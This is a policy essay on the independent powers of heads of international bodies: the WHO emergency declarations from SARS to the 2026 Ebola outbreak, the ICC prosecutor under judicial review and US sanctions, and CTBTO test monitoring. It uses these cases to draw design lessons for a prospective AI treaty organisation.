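A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might be an international emergency. Governments often have reasons to delay, so Article 9 also lets WHO use reports from unofficial sources such as doctors, newspapers and websites. Before acting on such a report, WHO must consult the government and try to verify it. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the danger, WHO can share what it knows with other states.

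WHO learned of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019, when its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day it asked Beijing for verification. China replied on 3 January, according to *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023), a presentation by the official who ran the secretariat for the International Health Regulations.

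Under the Regulations, an emergency is an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Article 12 requires the head to weigh information from the government concerned, the experts' advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic. A head who believes an emergency is under way consults that government. If they agree, the head asks an emergency committee what measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The government can present its case to the committee but cannot ask it to postpone the meeting.

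Under Article 48, the head chooses the committee's members, mostly from a standing roster. At least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. Under Article 49, the head "shall make the final determination", and neither the Board nor the Assembly votes on it. A state that thinks the head has misapplied the Regulations can take the dispute to the Assembly, which normally meets once a year.

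After declaring an emergency, the head must issue temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers or keeping borders open. These are advice that states can ignore. Under Article 15, they lapse after three months unless the head renews them, and they may not continue past the second annual Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly has relaxed the second limit by endorsing further recommendations on polio and COVID-19, as Dolea notes. Once an emergency is over, WHO can issue standing recommendations, which have no time limit under the Regulations, according to ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

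The declaration lasts until the head ends it, and the polio emergency declared in May 2014 was still in force nine years later. This weakness is worth avoiding in an AI treaty, because insurers and chip suppliers might respond more to a declaration of emergency than to any advice attached to it.

### SARS in 2003: travel advice without clear authority

When SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new virus, spread from southern China, the Regulations did not provide for declaring an emergency and required states to report only a few named diseases. China obstructed the entry of WHO's assessment teams in early 2003, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General, had no express power to warn the world, but WHO issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March (St. John, King and colleagues, *Border Screening for SARS*, 2005).

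On 23 April WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Toronto, Beijing and the Chinese province of Shanxi. It planned to keep the advice for three weeks, twice the disease's longest reported incubation period, according to PBS NewsHour's *WHO Warns Against Travel to Toronto, Beijing Due to SARS* (2003). The news agency IPS reported that Donald Low, a leader of Canada's response, said WHO had not discussed the outbreak with Canadian officials first. A senior WHO official later told Ontario's public inquiry, the SARS Commission, that an email giving notice had gone astray. The commission could not confirm this, according to its report *Spring of Fear*.

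Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Brundtland, and a delegation went to see her. On 29 April, six days after issuing the travel advice, she lifted it for Toronto. She said cases in the city had fallen, 20 days had passed since the last infection in the community, and Canada had promised to screen travellers, according to UN News' *WHO to take Toronto off SARS precautionary travel advisory* (2003).

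Those reasons were defensible, since twenty days is about twice the incubation period, the same measure WHO had used to set the length of the advice. But they also mean the last community infection occurred around 9 April, two weeks before WHO warned travellers away. Brundtland had no published criteria, so nobody could tell whether the evidence or the Canadian protest had changed her mind. Toronto had a second wave of cases in late May.

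Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, notes that Canada had objected to the advice about Toronto but not to WHO's right to issue such alerts. No other member protested. In May the Assembly recognised the practice in a resolution and asked the head to inform the government concerned before issuing an alert and to follow criteria developed with member states. The revised Regulations of 2005 made the new system binding. Brundtland had expanded the office much as Dag Hammarskjöld did at the UN, by acting first and getting the members' approval afterwards.

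### Influenza and Ebola: accusations of haste, then of delay

Margaret Chan, a later director-general, declared the first emergency under the new Regulations on 25 April 2009, four days after American officials published the first cases of a new H1N1 influenza. On 11 June she raised the alert to the highest level on WHO's separate scale for influenza pandemics. Several governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect at that level, so the announcement committed them to spending money, even though Chan had not ordered them to do anything. Most patients had a mild illness. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than a tenth of its people.

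A year later the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped to write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemics had taken money from drug companies. WHO had also kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret, saying this protected them from pressure. It published the names and their declared interests in August 2010, when the emergency ended. In 2011 an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and the lack of any measure of how severe a pandemic was.

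Chan was right that H1N1 was spreading around the world, and a 2012 study estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. But governments had linked their contracts to spread alone. The secrecy made the suspicion worse, because outsiders could not check who was advising her. An AI body would face the same difficulty more acutely, since many of the people able to judge advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. It could hardly exclude them all, but it could publish their interests before they gave any advice.

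Chan faced the opposite complaint over Ebola in West Africa. WHO announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said it was out of control. Chan convened the committee only in August. It advised her to declare an emergency, and she did so on 8 August. By then there had been more than 1,700 reported cases, most of them in three countries.

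Internal documents that AP published in 2015 showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. They feared it would anger the affected countries and harm their mining industries, and according to one document, it could be seen as a "hostile act". In July 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable.

The officials' fear had some basis. After the declaration, nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that it had not recommended, according to the same panel, so the alarm hurt the countries that had reported the disease. The accusations of 2010 may also have influenced Chan, although nobody has shown that they did. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. A declaration in June would not have saved most of them by itself, since the largest foreign relief efforts began only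 in September, several weeks after the August declaration.

### COVID-19 and mpox: two divided committees

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister, became Director-General in 2017. On 22 January 2020 he convened a committee on the new coronavirus, and its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was an emergency. He called them back the next day to consider the new restrictions in Wuhan, and accepted their advice not to declare one. On 30 January the committee changed its advice, and he declared an emergency the same day.

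In that week the number of confirmed cases rose from about 580 to about 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that Tedros could have declared an emergency by 22 January. It also found that most governments had waited through February to see what would happen. Many acted only after 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no consequences under the Regulations at the time. An earlier declaration would have removed an excuse for waiting, but these governments would probably have let the extra week pass without acting.

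A second review committee examined how the Regulations had worked during COVID-19. According to Dolea, it proposed that emergency committees should not have to reach a consensus, that their reports should record disagreements, and that WHO should show member states the evidence it gives the experts. By the next time an emergency committee was divided, WHO had begun to include members' differing views in its reports, without naming the members.

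That committee dealt with mpox, a disease related to smallpox, after Britain reported cases in May 2022. On 23 June it advised that the outbreak was not an emergency, and Tedros agreed. When it met again on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one, by the count widely reported at the time. Opponents pointed out that there had been few deaths and that cases were concentrated among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters stressed that the disease was spreading fast and might still be stopped.

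Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July. By then more than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had caught mpox, about five times as many as a month before. He was the first head of the WHO to declare an emergency without the committee's support. Legally, the head had always been free to do so, but until then heads had in practice followed the committee's advice.

Cases fell from August, as vaccination expanded and many men changed their behaviour, and by May 2023 the outbreak had caused about 87,000 known cases and 140 deaths. These figures fit either a false alarm or a successful one, so the declaration is easier to judge by its process than by its result. Tedros published both sides' arguments along with his own reasons, so governments knew the experts were divided when they decided how much to do.

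### The 2024 amendments

Reviewers of both the Ebola and the COVID-19 responses wanted a warning level below a full emergency. In January 2020, some members of the emergency committee thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because the Regulations offered only a yes or a no. An intermediate level lets the head issue a warning while the evidence is still weak, with less harm if the danger fades. Announcing a committee meeting does not tell governments what to do, although WHO's secretariat argued, according to Dolea, that it already works as an alert.

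When member states amended the Regulations in June 2024, they added a level above the emergency and none below it. The text appears in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely within and among states, or is at high risk of doing so;
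- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

The head must decide whether an emergency also meets this definition, after considering the same evidence and advice. The words "high risk" allow a declaration before hospitals are full, which should discourage a head from waiting for certainty. Governments now receive the evidence behind temporary recommendations and the names of the committee's members. When a government refuses its help, WHO now "should" share information about a serious risk, rather than "may". In the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, members asked the head to consult them on how WHO assesses risk before a declaration.

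The new level has few legal effects of its own so far. Under a separate pandemic agreement that the Assembly adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would supply WHO with part of their vaccine production during a pandemic emergency. Negotiators had not finished the annex needed for this by May 2026, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). If they finish it, companies will have a direct financial interest in the head's finding, as they did in 2009.

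Some governments wanted to make the head's recommendations binding. A review committee replied that the recommendations may work better if they are not mandatory, according to WHO's regional arm in the Americas (PAHO, 2023). This seems right for a power that one person holds. If a declaration automatically closed borders, the head would hesitate longer before making it, and governments would fight harder over who held the office.

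The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline that WHO (2024) had set for most states. American officials said the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions, but WHO's recommendations remain advice under the adopted text. In June 2024 the State Department, under President Biden, had said the amendments maintained "full respect for sovereignty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*.

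### Ebola in 2026: declaring before the committee met

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He was the first head of WHO to do so before convening a committee, as he told reporters three days later in remarks published by WHO (2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers and said the need for action was urgent. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

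The evidence was thin but alarming. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) listed eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more infections had gone undetected. Two people with no apparent link to each other had carried the virus to Kampala, Uganda's capital. There was no approved vaccine for this species of the virus.

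The first version of WHO's statement listed a case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, as confirmed, but a further test was negative and WHO corrected the text the same day. The finding did not depend on that case, because the Kampala cases had already shown international spread. A head who acts this early will sometimes get details wrong, but correcting them publicly does less harm than waiting for every test result.

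Tedros used the route in Article 12 for cases in which the affected governments agree. But the article also requires the head to consider the committee's advice, so a government that opposed the declaration could have disputed his reading. The committee agreed with him two days later, which settled the matter in practice. An AI treaty could explicitly let the head act first and require the experts to give a public opinion within, say, 72 hours.

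The fast declaration did not contain the disease. Uganda stopped its outbreak, with no new cases after 16 July, but in August the committee expressed "grave concern" about the Congolese epidemic, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November WHO (2026) had recorded more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces. Fighting in Ituri had displaced more than 100,000 people in the two months before the declaration, and the virus had circulated undetected for some time.

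### Late alarms and false ones

In the five outbreaks below, the head of the World Health Organization declared an emergency two days to four and a half months after the first public report of the disease.

| Outbreak | First public report | Declaration | Days between | Committee's position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 21 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 4 | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour |
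| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | In favour, after advising against a week earlier |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Divided |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | Not yet convened |

These intervals measure how fast the head acted, not how much the declarations helped. Experts cited in Business Standard's *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda* said the 2024 declaration over mpox in Africa did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to the affected countries quickly.

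A head rarely has to choose between an alarm now and no alarm at all. Usually the alternative is to wait another week for better evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *D* the extra harm if it is real and the head waits. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, and *q* the chance that a week's evidence would expose one. Waiting is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*qC* > *pD*.

If the danger has a 30 per cent chance of being real and waiting a week would expose half of all false alarms, waiting is worthwhile only if *C* is more than about 0.86 times *D*. When infections double every few days, *D* is very large and waiting is hard to justify. Waiting makes more sense when the danger grows slowly or a decisive test is due the next day.

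Heads and their committees have nevertheless tended to wait. During the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, the committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one. The incentives favour delay, because a false alarm harms particular countries that will complain at once, while the victims of a late alarm are scattered and may never know that an earlier warning was possible. The independent reviews corrected this only partly, since they reported a year or more after the decisions. But their criticism probably affected later conduct. In 2022 and 2026, Tedros did what the reviewers thought he should have done in 2020.

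Directors-general may also have acted more independently when they were not seeking re-election. Brundtland had already announced that she would not seek a second term when she warned travellers away from Toronto. Tedros followed his committee in 2020, when he still needed votes, but declared an emergency without its support two months after winning his last term. However, Chan waited to declare an emergency in 2014, even though she was also in her final term. These cases therefore give only limited support to the Clark and Johnson Sirleaf panel's proposal that the head serve a single seven-year term.

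### The American withdrawal

No government can veto a declaration, but a large contributor can punish the organisation afterwards. President Trump halted American payments to WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mismanaging the pandemic and helping China conceal it. He gave notice of withdrawal that July, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump gave notice again. His order cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, its lack of independence from member states' political influence, and dues he considered unfairly high.

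The complaint about independence had some basis. In January 2020 Tedros publicly praised China's openness while his staff complained in private that it was withholding data, according to recordings AP obtained. He may have judged that WHO would lose what access it had if he criticized China. Washington was therefore retaliating mainly for what it saw as deference to a rival, not for an alarm aimed at the United States, though blaming WHO also drew attention away from the American government's own slow response. A head who tries to avoid reprisals by staying on good terms with one great power may provoke them from another.

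The United States' notice period for leaving WHO expired in January 2026, but it had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, about 260 million dollars, CNA reported that May. In 1948, the United States had reserved the right to leave and accepted payment in full as a condition. WHO has not confirmed the American withdrawal or Argentina's later one. Diplomats thought it better to leave the American position unclear.

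Switzerland's health minister told the Assembly that WHO's budget had fallen by about 21 per cent, or nearly a billion dollars, and that the organization had cut hundreds of jobs. The United States had removed Bustani as head of the chemical weapons body, but it left Tedros in office and took away much of WHO's money. He could still declare the Ebola emergency in May, but he had fewer staff to detect outbreaks and respond to them.

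The founders of an AI body could limit this kind of pressure by capping any one member's share of the budget and collecting dues several years ahead. If a member left anyway, its money would be easier to replace than access to its laboratories. When a government leaves WHO, its neighbours can still report a virus that crosses the border, but a government that left an AI body could keep inspectors out.

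## The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court: own initiative under judges' review

The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) chooses which matters to pursue, but needs judges' permission to open a full investigation that no government has requested. The head of the World Health Organization, by contrast, can declare an emergency against the advice of experts. The ICC sits in The Hague and tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has 125 member states, which do not include the United States, China or Russia.

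The prosecutor runs an independent office within the court, not the whole court. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty (International Criminal Court, 2021), member states elect the prosecutor by secret ballot and an absolute majority for a single nine-year term. No state has a veto, and a serving prosecutor never has to ask governments for re-election.

### The compromise of 1998

In 1994, a UN commission of lawyers finished an early draft of the Statute that let only states and the Security Council start cases. Supporters of a stronger court objected that governments rarely accuse one another, and wanted a prosecutor who could act on evidence from victims and charities. The United States and other sceptics feared that an official who answered to no government would bring political cases, especially against countries that send troops abroad.

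Argentina and Germany proposed a compromise, which became Article 15 of the Statute. The prosecutor could open an investigation without waiting for a complaint from a government, but only if judges approved it first. The judges, like the prosecutor, did not answer to governments. The compromise satisfied most of the sceptics but not the United States, which voted against the Statute in July 1998.

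The negotiators also changed the Security Council's role. Under the 1994 draft, the court needed the Council's permission to prosecute cases arising from a situation the Council was treating as a threat to peace, so one permanent member could have blocked a prosecution with a veto. Singapore suggested reversing the rule. Under Article 16, the court can proceed unless the Council passes a resolution suspending the investigation or prosecution for 12 months. The suspension and each renewal need nine votes and no veto, so a single veto can now prevent a suspension.

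In 2013 African governments tried to suspend the cases against Kenya's president and his deputy, but got only seven votes in the UN Security Council. The United States had more success in 2002, when it threatened to veto UN peacekeeping missions. The Council then gave peacekeepers from non-member countries a year's protection from the court, and renewed it once. Because the protection expired each year, the United States needed a new majority to keep it, and in 2004 it gave up on a second renewal for lack of votes.

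### What the judges check

The prosecutor can open a preliminary examination without permission and draw on information from states, UN bodies, private organisations and witnesses who come to The Hague. If the prosecutor then sees a "reasonable basis to proceed", he or she must ask a Pre-Trial Chamber of three judges, two of whom can decide, to authorise an investigation. Victims may give the judges their views. If the judges also see a reasonable basis, and the case appears to fall within the court's jurisdiction, they "shall" authorise the investigation. If they refuse, the prosecutor can apply again with new facts.

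The evidence required rises at each later stage, as the judges explained in the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 15 of the Rome Statute* (2019).

| Step | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A reasonable basis to proceed |
| Issuing an arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime |
| Sending the accused to trial | Substantial grounds to believe it |
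| Conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

An AI treaty could apply the same principle. The head might need only a plausible suspicion to ask a company for records, stronger evidence to send inspectors, and the strongest evidence to halt a training run.

Article 18 gives governments another way to slow the prosecutor down. Within a month of hearing about an investigation, a state can reply that it is dealing with the crimes itself, and the prosecutor must then leave the investigation to that state unless the judges decide otherwise. Meanwhile, the prosecutor can ask the judges for permission to secure evidence that might disappear. This exception would matter even more for AI, where a company can delete records in seconds.

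The judges also have some control over inaction. If the prosecutor declines to investigate a matter that a state or the Security Council has referred, whoever referred it can ask the judges to review that decision, and the judges can ask the prosecutor to reconsider.

### Two rulings on Afghanistan

The prosecutor's office began examining Afghanistan in 2006. On 20 November 2017 Fatou Bensouda, then prosecutor, asked the judges for permission to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, and American soldiers and CIA officers suspected of torturing detainees. Afghanistan had joined the court, so the court had jurisdiction over crimes on Afghan territory whatever the suspects' nationality. Bensouda gave the judges 20,157 pages of supporting material. Of the 699 submissions they received on behalf of victims, 680 welcomed an investigation.

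On 12 April 2019 the judges refused to authorise the investigation. They accepted that there was a reasonable basis to believe the crimes had happened, that the crimes were grave enough, and that no national court was dealing with those most responsible. But they held that an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice", a phrase in Article 53 that the Statute does not define. They reasoned that many of the events were more than ten years old, governments had barely cooperated, and evidence and suspects might be out of reach. An investigation would also take money from cases with better prospects. In the judges' view, the prosecutor alone decided whether and when to apply, but once an application was made, they had to review every judgement behind it, including whether the investigation was likely to succeed.

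The worry about money was reasonable, since an office that pursues hopeless cases has less to spend on other cases. But the ruling rewarded obstruction, because a government that withheld evidence made an investigation less likely to succeed and so, on this reasoning, harder to justify. The United States had revoked Bensouda's visa a week earlier. There is no evidence that the judges gave in to pressure, although they cited political changes in "key States" as a reason to expect little cooperation.

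Five appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision on 5 March 2020 and authorised the investigation themselves. According to ASIL's summary of the judgment, they held that the prosecutor, not the Pre-Trial Chamber, should weigh the interests of justice. Under Article 15, the judges check only the factual basis and the jurisdiction. Under Article 53, the prosecutor considers whether there are substantial reasons against investigating, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that an investigation would do good. Trahan (2020), in *The Significance of the ICC Appeals Chamber’s Ruling in the Afghanistan Situation*, welcomed the confirmation of the prosecutor's discretion.

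The appeal judges' division of labour seems the better one. Judges are good at assessing whether evidence meets a standard, but they know much less than the prosecutor about what else the office could be doing. The drawback is that priorities then depend on one person. Karim Khan, who succeeded Bensouda in June 2021, announced that September that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the Afghan branch of Islamic State. He gave the alleged American crimes, the most contested part of Bensouda's case, a lower priority because money was short. The discretion she had successfully defended allowed him to do this without the judges' approval.

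The proceedings were far too slow to be a model for emergencies. More than two years passed between Bensouda's request and the appeal ruling. The Afghan government then asked to handle the cases itself, and the judges did not let the investigation resume until 31 October 2022 (International Criminal Court, 2023). But judges can work faster. In 2017 they secretly authorised an investigation in Burundi after about seven weeks, two days before the country's withdrawal from the court took effect. An AI treaty could keep a few judges on call, give them 48 hours to rule on an inspection, and let the inspection go ahead if they miss the deadline.

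Judges granted requests of this kind on Kenya, Côte d'Ivoire, Georgia and Burundi before refusing one for the first time, on Afghanistan. This record could mean that the check is weak, or that prosecutors prepare carefully because they expect to be reviewed. The volume of material on Afghanistan suggests that preparation is at least part of the explanation.

### Sanctions on officials, then on the court

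In September 2020 the United States imposed financial sanctions on Bensouda and a senior member of her staff. President Biden lifted them the following April. In February 2025 President Trump authorised new sanctions, three months after ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Khan, who had requested the warrants, was the first target.

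The United States soon sanctioned judges too. According to Fredly (2026), in *Judge Refuses To Block Trump's Sanctions On ICC Judges*, it sanctioned Kimberly Prost and Solomy Balungi Bossa for having sat on the appeal panel in the Afghanistan case five years earlier. The sanctions froze their New York bank accounts, and they say they cannot use credit cards. With a third judge, Reine Alapini-Gansou, they called their position "tantamount to the financial death penalty". Requiring judges to approve the prosecutor's initiative therefore did not protect the prosecutor, and it exposed the judges to sanctions as well.

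The three judges sued the US government on 24 June 2026 (Psaledakis, 2026, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*). On 23 November a federal judge in New York, Jesse Furman, refused to suspend the sanctions and dismissed every claim except the one that the choice of these three people was arbitrary. Furman called the sanctions a sharp departure from America's long defence of international judges' independence, but one that his court was "not free to second-guess" (JNS, *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*). In a separate ruling he held that the US constitution protects people who want to submit evidence to the ICC.

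By then the United States had gone further, imposing sanctions on the entire court on 9 October while allowing some transactions to continue for six months. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the aim was to shield Americans from prosecution. The government presented the six months as a chance for member states to negotiate, but Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) called it an ultimatum that would let Washington decide whom the court could prosecute.

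The court has replaced Microsoft's software, paid staff part of their salaries in advance and received Japan's annual contribution early, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. It still needs a bank, and diplomats are discussing whether the European Central Bank could hold its money. An AI body would be more exposed to US sanctions, because it would probably need American chips, cloud computing and models for its daily work. Its founders could spread its accounts and computers across several countries, and ask members to pass laws forbidding their banks and companies to comply with foreign sanctions against it.

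Some member states would rather make concessions. Proposals include exempting sitting heads of state, or the citizens of countries outside the court. Two thirds of the members would have to approve such an amendment before ratification could begin. Infokava cites an estimate that they could not vote before December 2027, but American companies must end their dealings with the court around April 2027. A slow amendment procedure makes it harder for a powerful state to force a permanent change by setting a short deadline, though members can still leave, and seven have announced in the past year that they will.

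### The removal of Karim Khan

In October 2024 the public learned that a junior lawyer on Khan's staff had accused him of sexual misconduct. The lawyer later said publicly that he had coerced her into sex. Khan denies any sexual relationship with her. The court's oversight unit had closed a first inquiry in May 2024, when she did not make a formal complaint. The members' representatives then asked the UN's internal investigators, who had no stake in the court, to investigate. Khan stayed in charge of the office, and of many potential witnesses, until he went on leave in May 2025.

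The outside inquiry, conducted by UN investigators, made 137 findings but did not conclude that Khan had committed misconduct, according to his lawyer, Tayab Ali. *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan* (Alacaci and Guldogan, 2026) reports that Ali also said three senior judges from outside the court reviewed the evidence and unanimously decided on 9 March 2026 that it did not establish misconduct. The Bureau, a committee of diplomats that acts for the members between their meetings, disagreed. It found a sexual relationship with a subordinate proved "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Cameroon Concord News' *International Criminal Court removes Karim Khan as chief prosecutor*, and thought no such relationship could be appropriate given his power over her. In June the Bureau suspended Khan and recommended his removal.

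The members removed him on 24 July 2026 by 82 votes to 13, with 15 abstentions, according to AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026). They had never removed a prosecutor before. Article 46 requires an absolute majority of all members, which is 63 of 125. For a judge it requires a recommendation from two thirds of the other judges and then the votes of two thirds of the members:

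125 × 2/3 ≈ 83.3, so 84 votes.

Khan would thus have kept his post, by two votes, under the rule that protects judges.

Khan's lawyers complained that the members had dropped a separate vote on whether misconduct had occurred, which would have needed two thirds. Dropping it probably made no difference, because the members normally count only votes for and against on matters of substance, so 64 of the 95 would have been enough. The lawyers' other complaint, that neither they nor Khan could address the meeting, is more serious. Article 46 gives an accused official "full opportunity" to present evidence and make submissions, but does not require the members themselves to hear them.

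Khan faced a specific charge under an existing removal clause, which still gave him more protection than José Bustani, whose dismissal from the chemical weapons body a tribunal found unlawful. Khan intends to challenge the decision, though Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* says he is unlikely to succeed. The main defect was that nobody had settled in advance whose view of the evidence would prevail. The diplomats may have judged the evidence correctly, but overruling three judges made their decision easy to call political. The founders of an AI body could bar members from voting to remove the head for misconduct unless an independent panel has first found that it occurred.

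The case also became linked to the warrants over Gaza. Israel's ambassador to the UN said that Khan had sought the warrants to distract attention from the allegations, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), while some of his supporters insinuated that his accuser was working for Israel. The warrants remain in force because judges issued them and only judges can withdraw them, according to Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. Anyone who thinks Khan had bad motives still has to explain why three judges found the evidence sufficient. A warning or finding that rested on his word alone would have been much easier to dismiss after his removal. His removal did not placate Washington either, where a State Department spokesman welcomed the vote but called him "only one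 small cog" in a corrupt institution.

Khan's two deputies, Nazhat Shameem Khan of Fiji and Mame Mandiaye Niang of Senegal, have run the office since May 2025, according to *International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor pushed out over misconduct claims* (So, 2026). The members are not expected to elect a successor before 2027. The office can function this long without a prosecutor because Article 42 lets deputies perform any of the prosecutor's acts. It also requires the deputies to have different nationalities from the prosecutor and each other, so a vacancy does not leave someone from the prosecutor's country in charge. But the United States has also sanctioned both deputies.

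The deputies are less independent of the prosecutor than they could be. Members choose each deputy from three candidates nominated by the prosecutor, and can remove a deputy only on the prosecutor's recommendation. Taken literally, the removal rule means that nobody can start removing a deputy while the prosecutor's post is empty. An AI body's members could elect its deputies directly and have one of them take over as soon as a serious inquiry into the head began. A hostile government might then arrange a complaint to sideline the head, so an independent panel should have to find the complaint credible, within perhaps two weeks, before a deputy takes over.

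## Heads who supply facts and leave judgment to states: nuclear tests and aviation

A prosecutor has to decide who may have done wrong, which gives the governments concerned a reason to attack the prosecutor. The head of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna largely avoids this problem, because the staff record and analyse the signals from explosions but only governments decide whether an explosion was nuclear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency in Montreal that sets safety rules for flights between countries, leaves accusations to a council of states.

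The 1996 test-ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*. It is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it and nine have not. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) lists the nine as the United States, China, Iran, Egypt, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

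In the meantime, a preparatory commission of the signatories runs the monitoring network, and an Executive Secretary leads the commission's staff. If the treaty enters into force, the members will appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, on the recommendation of a 51-member Executive Council. The treaty has no procedure for dismissing the Director-General.

### Readings for every member

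The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to the CTBTO (2017). Of the stations, 170 record shaking in the ground, 11 record sound in the oceans and 60 record low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases. Robert Floyd, the current Executive Secretary, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in autumn 2026 that the network could detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, which is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes.

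States own and operate the stations, which send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Under Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the staff must give all members "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to the stored data. The head therefore cannot favour one government by showing it a reading first or withholding one from its rival. José Bustani described a dispute over copies of inspection reports at the chemical weapons body, which could hardly arise here because every member already has access to the data.

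The treaty's protocol, in the text published by the CTBTO (2023), leaves "final judgements" about the nature of any event to states. The data centre may still apply standard criteria to screen out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and it gives figures for how well each event meets those criteria. Its staff can mark an event as probably harmless, but cannot officially declare one a nuclear test. A government without its own seismologists can ask the centre to help identify an event. The analysis counts as that government's work, though every member can see it.

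### North Korea's test of September 2017

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, an explosion shook North Korea's nuclear test site. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, and members received the data immediately. The first automatic analysis followed about an hour later, and refined versions followed within four and six hours. On 5 September human analysts issued a bulletin that described the event as consistent with a man-made explosion. They had raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometres.

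On the day of the explosion, Lassina Zerbo, then Executive Secretary, publicly described an "unusual seismic event" and said what it would mean "if confirmed as a nuclear test" (CTBTO, 2017). North Korea announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Zerbo told reporters that his organisation tried not to speculate about that claim, but he said the event was much larger than earlier ones (Reuters, *CTBTO says North Korea nuclear test 'much larger' than previous events*, 2017).

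The commission's chair, Panama's ambassador, spoke for member states and went further. In *Statement by the Chairperson of the Preparatory Commission*, Franceschi Navarro (2017) said that a nuclear test had probably caused the signals. The next day, in CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017), Zerbo condemned "the announced nuclear test". By calling the test "announced", he relied on North Korea's own claim and avoided giving a verdict himself.

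The CTBTO held that it could classify North Korea's 2017 explosion as nuclear only after detecting radioactivity from it in the air. Detection had taken about 55 days after the 2013 test. The stations never detected any from the 2017 test, North Korea's largest, so the organisation never confirmed it as nuclear by its own standard. Yet in 2026 Floyd counted it among six tests that North Korea had "conducted and declared".

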